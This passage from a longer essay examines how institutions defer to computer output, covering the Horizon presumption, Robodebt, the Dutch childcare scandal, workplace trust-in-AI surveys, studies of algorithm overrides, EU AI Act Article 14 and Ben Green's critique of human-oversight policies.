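The presumption remained in force after the convictions were overturned. In May 2022, more than two years after the judgment, a justice minister said that the government had "no plans to review" it. In January 2025 a new government asked for views on whether the presumption was still suitable. It was considering a reform that would cover evidence generated by software, including accounting systems, fraud detectors and AI, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. Elkington thinks such a boundary would be unworkable.

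Ministers of both main parties have defended the presumption, arguing that nearly every criminal case now involves computer evidence, so a change could cause long delays. Baroness Kidron answered that evidence so common ought not to "remain above the law". In March 2026 Lord Arbuthnot, citing what the minister had written to him, told the House of Lords that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a strict process of authentication. He added that criminal justice in those countries had not "ground to a halt" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026), but he gave no figures on how long their trials take.

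The debate was about an amendment by Baroness Chakrabarti that would have abolished the presumption. The court would have had to satisfy itself that computer evidence was reliable if anyone reasonably challenged it. Lord Keen, a Conservative spokesman, said the need for change was "now clear" and asked what had happened to the consultation, which had closed almost a year before (his speech is on Parallel Parliament). Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister promised further work. Arbuthnot had understood from the minister that she meant to act through the rules of criminal procedure.

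By September 2026 the government had published no response to the consultation. The next rule changes, in the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), took effect in October and did not alter the hearsay rules, which cover most computer records. In late 2026 a court in England or Wales therefore still starts by assuming that the computer was working.

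Kidron and others think AI makes this more dangerous. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, argue that the presumption undermines the presumption of innocence, especially when nobody can see how a system reached its result. An accounting bug leaves a wrong sum that an expert may be able to trace. If a program estimates that two faces match, there may be no faulty step to find, so a defendant could hardly produce evidence of one.

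### Robodebt

The computer in Australia's Robodebt scheme worked as its designers intended. From 2015 the government compared the earnings that welfare recipients had reported with their yearly income in tax records. Recipients report earnings every fortnight, so the program divided the yearly figure by 26.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The program spreads the A$26,000 over the whole year and records her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she claimed benefits. It therefore calculates that she owes money. People in her position who could not produce payslips, sometimes from years before, got a bill.

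Staff had previously checked such mismatches by hand and pursued about 20,000 a year. With most of the human checking gone, the department sent about 20,000 notices a week at the scheme's height. Section 69 would not have prevented this, because the computer was operating properly and its division was correct. The error was treating an average as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

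The government wanted savings, and officials designed the scheme as a cheap way to get them, not out of trust in a computer. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the department had legal advice in 2014 that averaging income in this way would not be lawful without new legislation. The deference came from staff and recipients, who had to treat the program's result as a debt until somebody disproved it. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice, and other recipients could not cite the rulings because the tribunal did not publish such decisions. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

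### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of defrauding the childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a self-learning program to score applications for risk, and for several years the program took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A civil servant then reviewed the applications with high scores. Amnesty International found in 2021 that these reviewers got no explanation of why the program had picked out a case, so they had no basis for disagreeing with it even though they were allowed to.

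Most of the harm, though, came from decisions people made without a computer program. Officials investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency and assumed that most were cheating. They read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove a small part of the costs had to repay the entire allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned a month later.

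None of these three scandals involved a language model, and only the Dutch one involved machine learning. In each, officials wanted to recover money, and the computer helped them do it on a larger scale, or with more apparent certainty, than they could have managed otherwise. That fits Mumford, who expected computers to strengthen people who already held power, better than it fits Postman's clerk, who thinks the computer has settled the matter.

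| System | What the computer produced | What people had to prove | What officials already wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Branch accounts with shortfalls | That the software was at fault | To recover losses and protect the system's reputation |
| Robodebt | Debts based on average income | What they had earned each fortnight, years earlier | To save money on welfare |
| Dutch risk model | A score for each application | That every part of the claim was correct | To be seen to stamp out fraud |

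The third column matters most. In all three cases the institution made the people with the least information prove that it was wrong.

### Executives who trust AI more than themselves

In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work, all at companies with at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports the share of each group who said they trust AI more than their own judgment.

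| Group | People surveyed | Trust AI more than their own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | 503 | 32.8% |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
| Individual contributors | 2,952 | 16.3% |

Managers were slightly more likely than executives to say they trust AI more than themselves, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The clearer difference is between people who supervise others and people who don't. About 24% of the whole sample gave this answer, so most people who use AI at work still say they trust themselves at least as much.

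Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, thinks AI suits executives because it is good at summaries, while individual contributors more often need a specific answer to a problem. If so, the contributors may see more of its mistakes. But the survey answers are hard to interpret without knowing which tasks respondents had in mind. An executive who trusts AI over herself to summarise a contract may be right to do so, and she might still never let it choose a supplier. Peck does not give the exact wording of the question, and points out that the survey measured how much people say they trust AI, not whether they follow its advice on important decisions.

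Managers' trust in computers matters more than other people's because managers can turn it into a rule. A manager who trusts a program can make its recommendation the default, set targets that assume staff will accept it, or ask for a written explanation when they don't. Tony Bader, a technology company executive, warns in *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion piece, that oversight becomes "ceremonial" if managers must defend every departure from an algorithm's recommendation. Bader offers no data on how often this happens, but public agencies have provided some.

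### What happens when staff may overrule the computer

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish privacy group, attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of superiors. Nobody had shown that the program was right often enough to justify so few changes. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government dropped it the following year.

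Doctors, by contrast, overrode between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about the drugs they were prescribing, according to a 2006 review of earlier studies. They could dismiss a warning with a click or two, and had learned that many were trivial. The risk is that a doctor used to dismissing useless warnings will also dismiss one about a fatal allergy.

Staff sometimes catch a computer's mistakes even when doing so is inconvenient. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a child-protection program show wrong risk scores for some of the reports it received. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that call workers were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, although they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. This is direct evidence that officials do not always accept what the computer produces. The workers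 also had the caller's account and the family's records in front of them. Such information was much harder for the Dutch reviewers to use because they had no explanation of the computer's result.

Overruling an algorithm more often doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In a 2023 paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. They reported that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Deferring more would have improved the court's decisions on average, but it would also have meant losing some of the good overrides made by that 10%.

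A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests the opposite. A judge saw a risk score in some cases, chosen at random. In 2025 Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported that the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following it automatically would have made them worse. So whether judges overrule a computer too often depends on the computer and the judge, and a court can't know unless it records how its overrides turn out.

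A computer's advice can also help people who are free to ignore it. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues described a study, run by the clinics' operator and OpenAI, of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an AI assistant that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant, though patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better. The same year Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills reported a randomised trial in which child-protection teams could see an algorithm's risk score. Children in the cases they handled had fewer hospital visits for injuries, and the score seems to have let the teams focus more on other details of the case.

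These results count against claim 6 as a general rule, but they also suggest when it holds. The Polish clerks had little time and something to fear, and the program's answer was the default. The clinicians in Nairobi got a warning only after making their own decision.

### The duty to oversee AI

European law now requires somebody to be able to overrule AI in important decisions. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include programs that help to decide who gets welfare benefits, a job or a loan. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying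 on the output". Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The duty was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed new dates of December 2027 for systems such as those used in welfare and recruitment, and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

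Article 14 would have done little about two of the three scandals. Horizon was accounting software, and Robodebt followed a simple rule that people had written, so neither would probably count as AI under the Act. The Dutch risk model would count, but a civil servant already reviewed its high scores, so the authority could have claimed human oversight. To decide whether that review met Article 14, a court would have had to decide whether someone can interpret a score without knowing the reasons for it.

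Being aware of automation bias may not help much either, since many of the students Jones and colleagues studied followed false advice despite a warning. Feedback did help them, but the article does not require anyone to tell overseers how their past decisions turned out.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks duties of this kind can do harm. In 2022 he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people can't do this reliably because they follow bad advice and override good advice. He also argued that by relying on this oversight, the policies make it look safe to use algorithms that no agency should have adopted. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the program can blame the official who failed to catch the mistake.

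Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed kind of human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. This would shift the burden of proof from people in the position of Horizon's victims to the agency, which would first have to show that its system was good enough.

Robodebt is the best counterexample to the more pessimistic reading of Green's argument. When the government removed most of the human checking, wrongful debts multiplied, so even imperfect oversight had been protecting people. Green could answer that his procedure would have stopped Robodebt before it began, because the department would have had to explain publicly why an average proved a debt. He would probably be right, provided that officials disclosed the legal advice they had kept from others.

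The child-protection workers in Allegheny County also pose a problem for Green's argument, because they did notice wrong scores. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power over the outcome, understanding of the situation and self-control, along with the right intentions. These conditions can be used to check whether Green's objection applies in a given case. The Polish clerks had too little power in practice, and the Dutch reviewers had too little understanding. Johann Laux, who accepts much of Green's case, suggested in 2023 that institutions should plan for overseers to fail, for instance by having others check their work and rotating the people who do it.

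Neither reply addresses Green's point about legitimacy, which is that an agency can more easily defend using a faulty program if a person signs off each decision, regardless of how carefully that person works. The remedy is to make agencies publish how often their staff overrule the program and how often an independent check shows that they should have.

### Courts and inquiries that overruled the computer

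In all three scandals, an institution eventually declared that the computer's output did not justify what officials had done. Courts in Britain and Australia ruled against the state, and the Dutch parliament condemned both itself and the government. A Polish court also struck down the sorting of the unemployed. None of this could have happened if the computer had been the final authority, which counts strongly against Mumford's picture of a megamachine ruled by a Central Computer.

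It counts less against a weaker version of claim 6, in which institutions treat the computer as right until someone forces them to stop. Horizon had been in use for twenty years when Fraser gave judgment, and Robodebt ran for more than four. The corrections came mainly from claimants, journalists and a few stubborn politicians, many of whom suffered greatly for their persistence. Claim 6 would be completely wrong only if officials overruled the computer when people objected. The Post Office and the Australian department instead kept defending its results long after they had reason to doubt them.

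The corrections are also incomplete. In March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, and Lord Beamish said in the debate that it seemed to be "carrying on the argument that the computer cannot be wrong" (speech printed by Parallel Parliament). Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that by June an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe. Britain's benefits department had also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, and in July its review of those cases was running late, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). The public can now, however, track the Horizon inquiry's recommendations on a dashboard, which the Cabinet Office introduced in March and updated in October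 (*Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry*, 2026).

We also know only about the errors that somebody exposed. Mason writes that nobody knows how many other prosecutions the presumption has affected. We can't tell from three scandals that ended in correction how often errors are corrected, because wrong results that nobody overturned still look correct.

In the United States, a judicial committee has tried to act before a scandal by proposing a new rule of evidence, Rule 707, for cases in which someone offers a machine's conclusions without an expert witness to explain them. Courts could admit such evidence only if it met the standard for expert testimony, which includes reliable methods (US Courts, 2025). The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments. Some lawyers have warned that judges already accept AI evidence at face value, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face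 Decisive Votes*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) was still reviewing the proposal in May. Like section 69, Rule 707 would put the burden on the party that relies on the machine, but that party would have to show that the method is reliable, not only that the computer was working.

Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics* reports that British prosecutors are to get AI tools to help with disclosure in economic crime cases. A good tool might find a record of software bugs that a tired investigator would miss. But if the tool misses such a record, the defence won't know to ask for it, just as the subpostmasters didn't.
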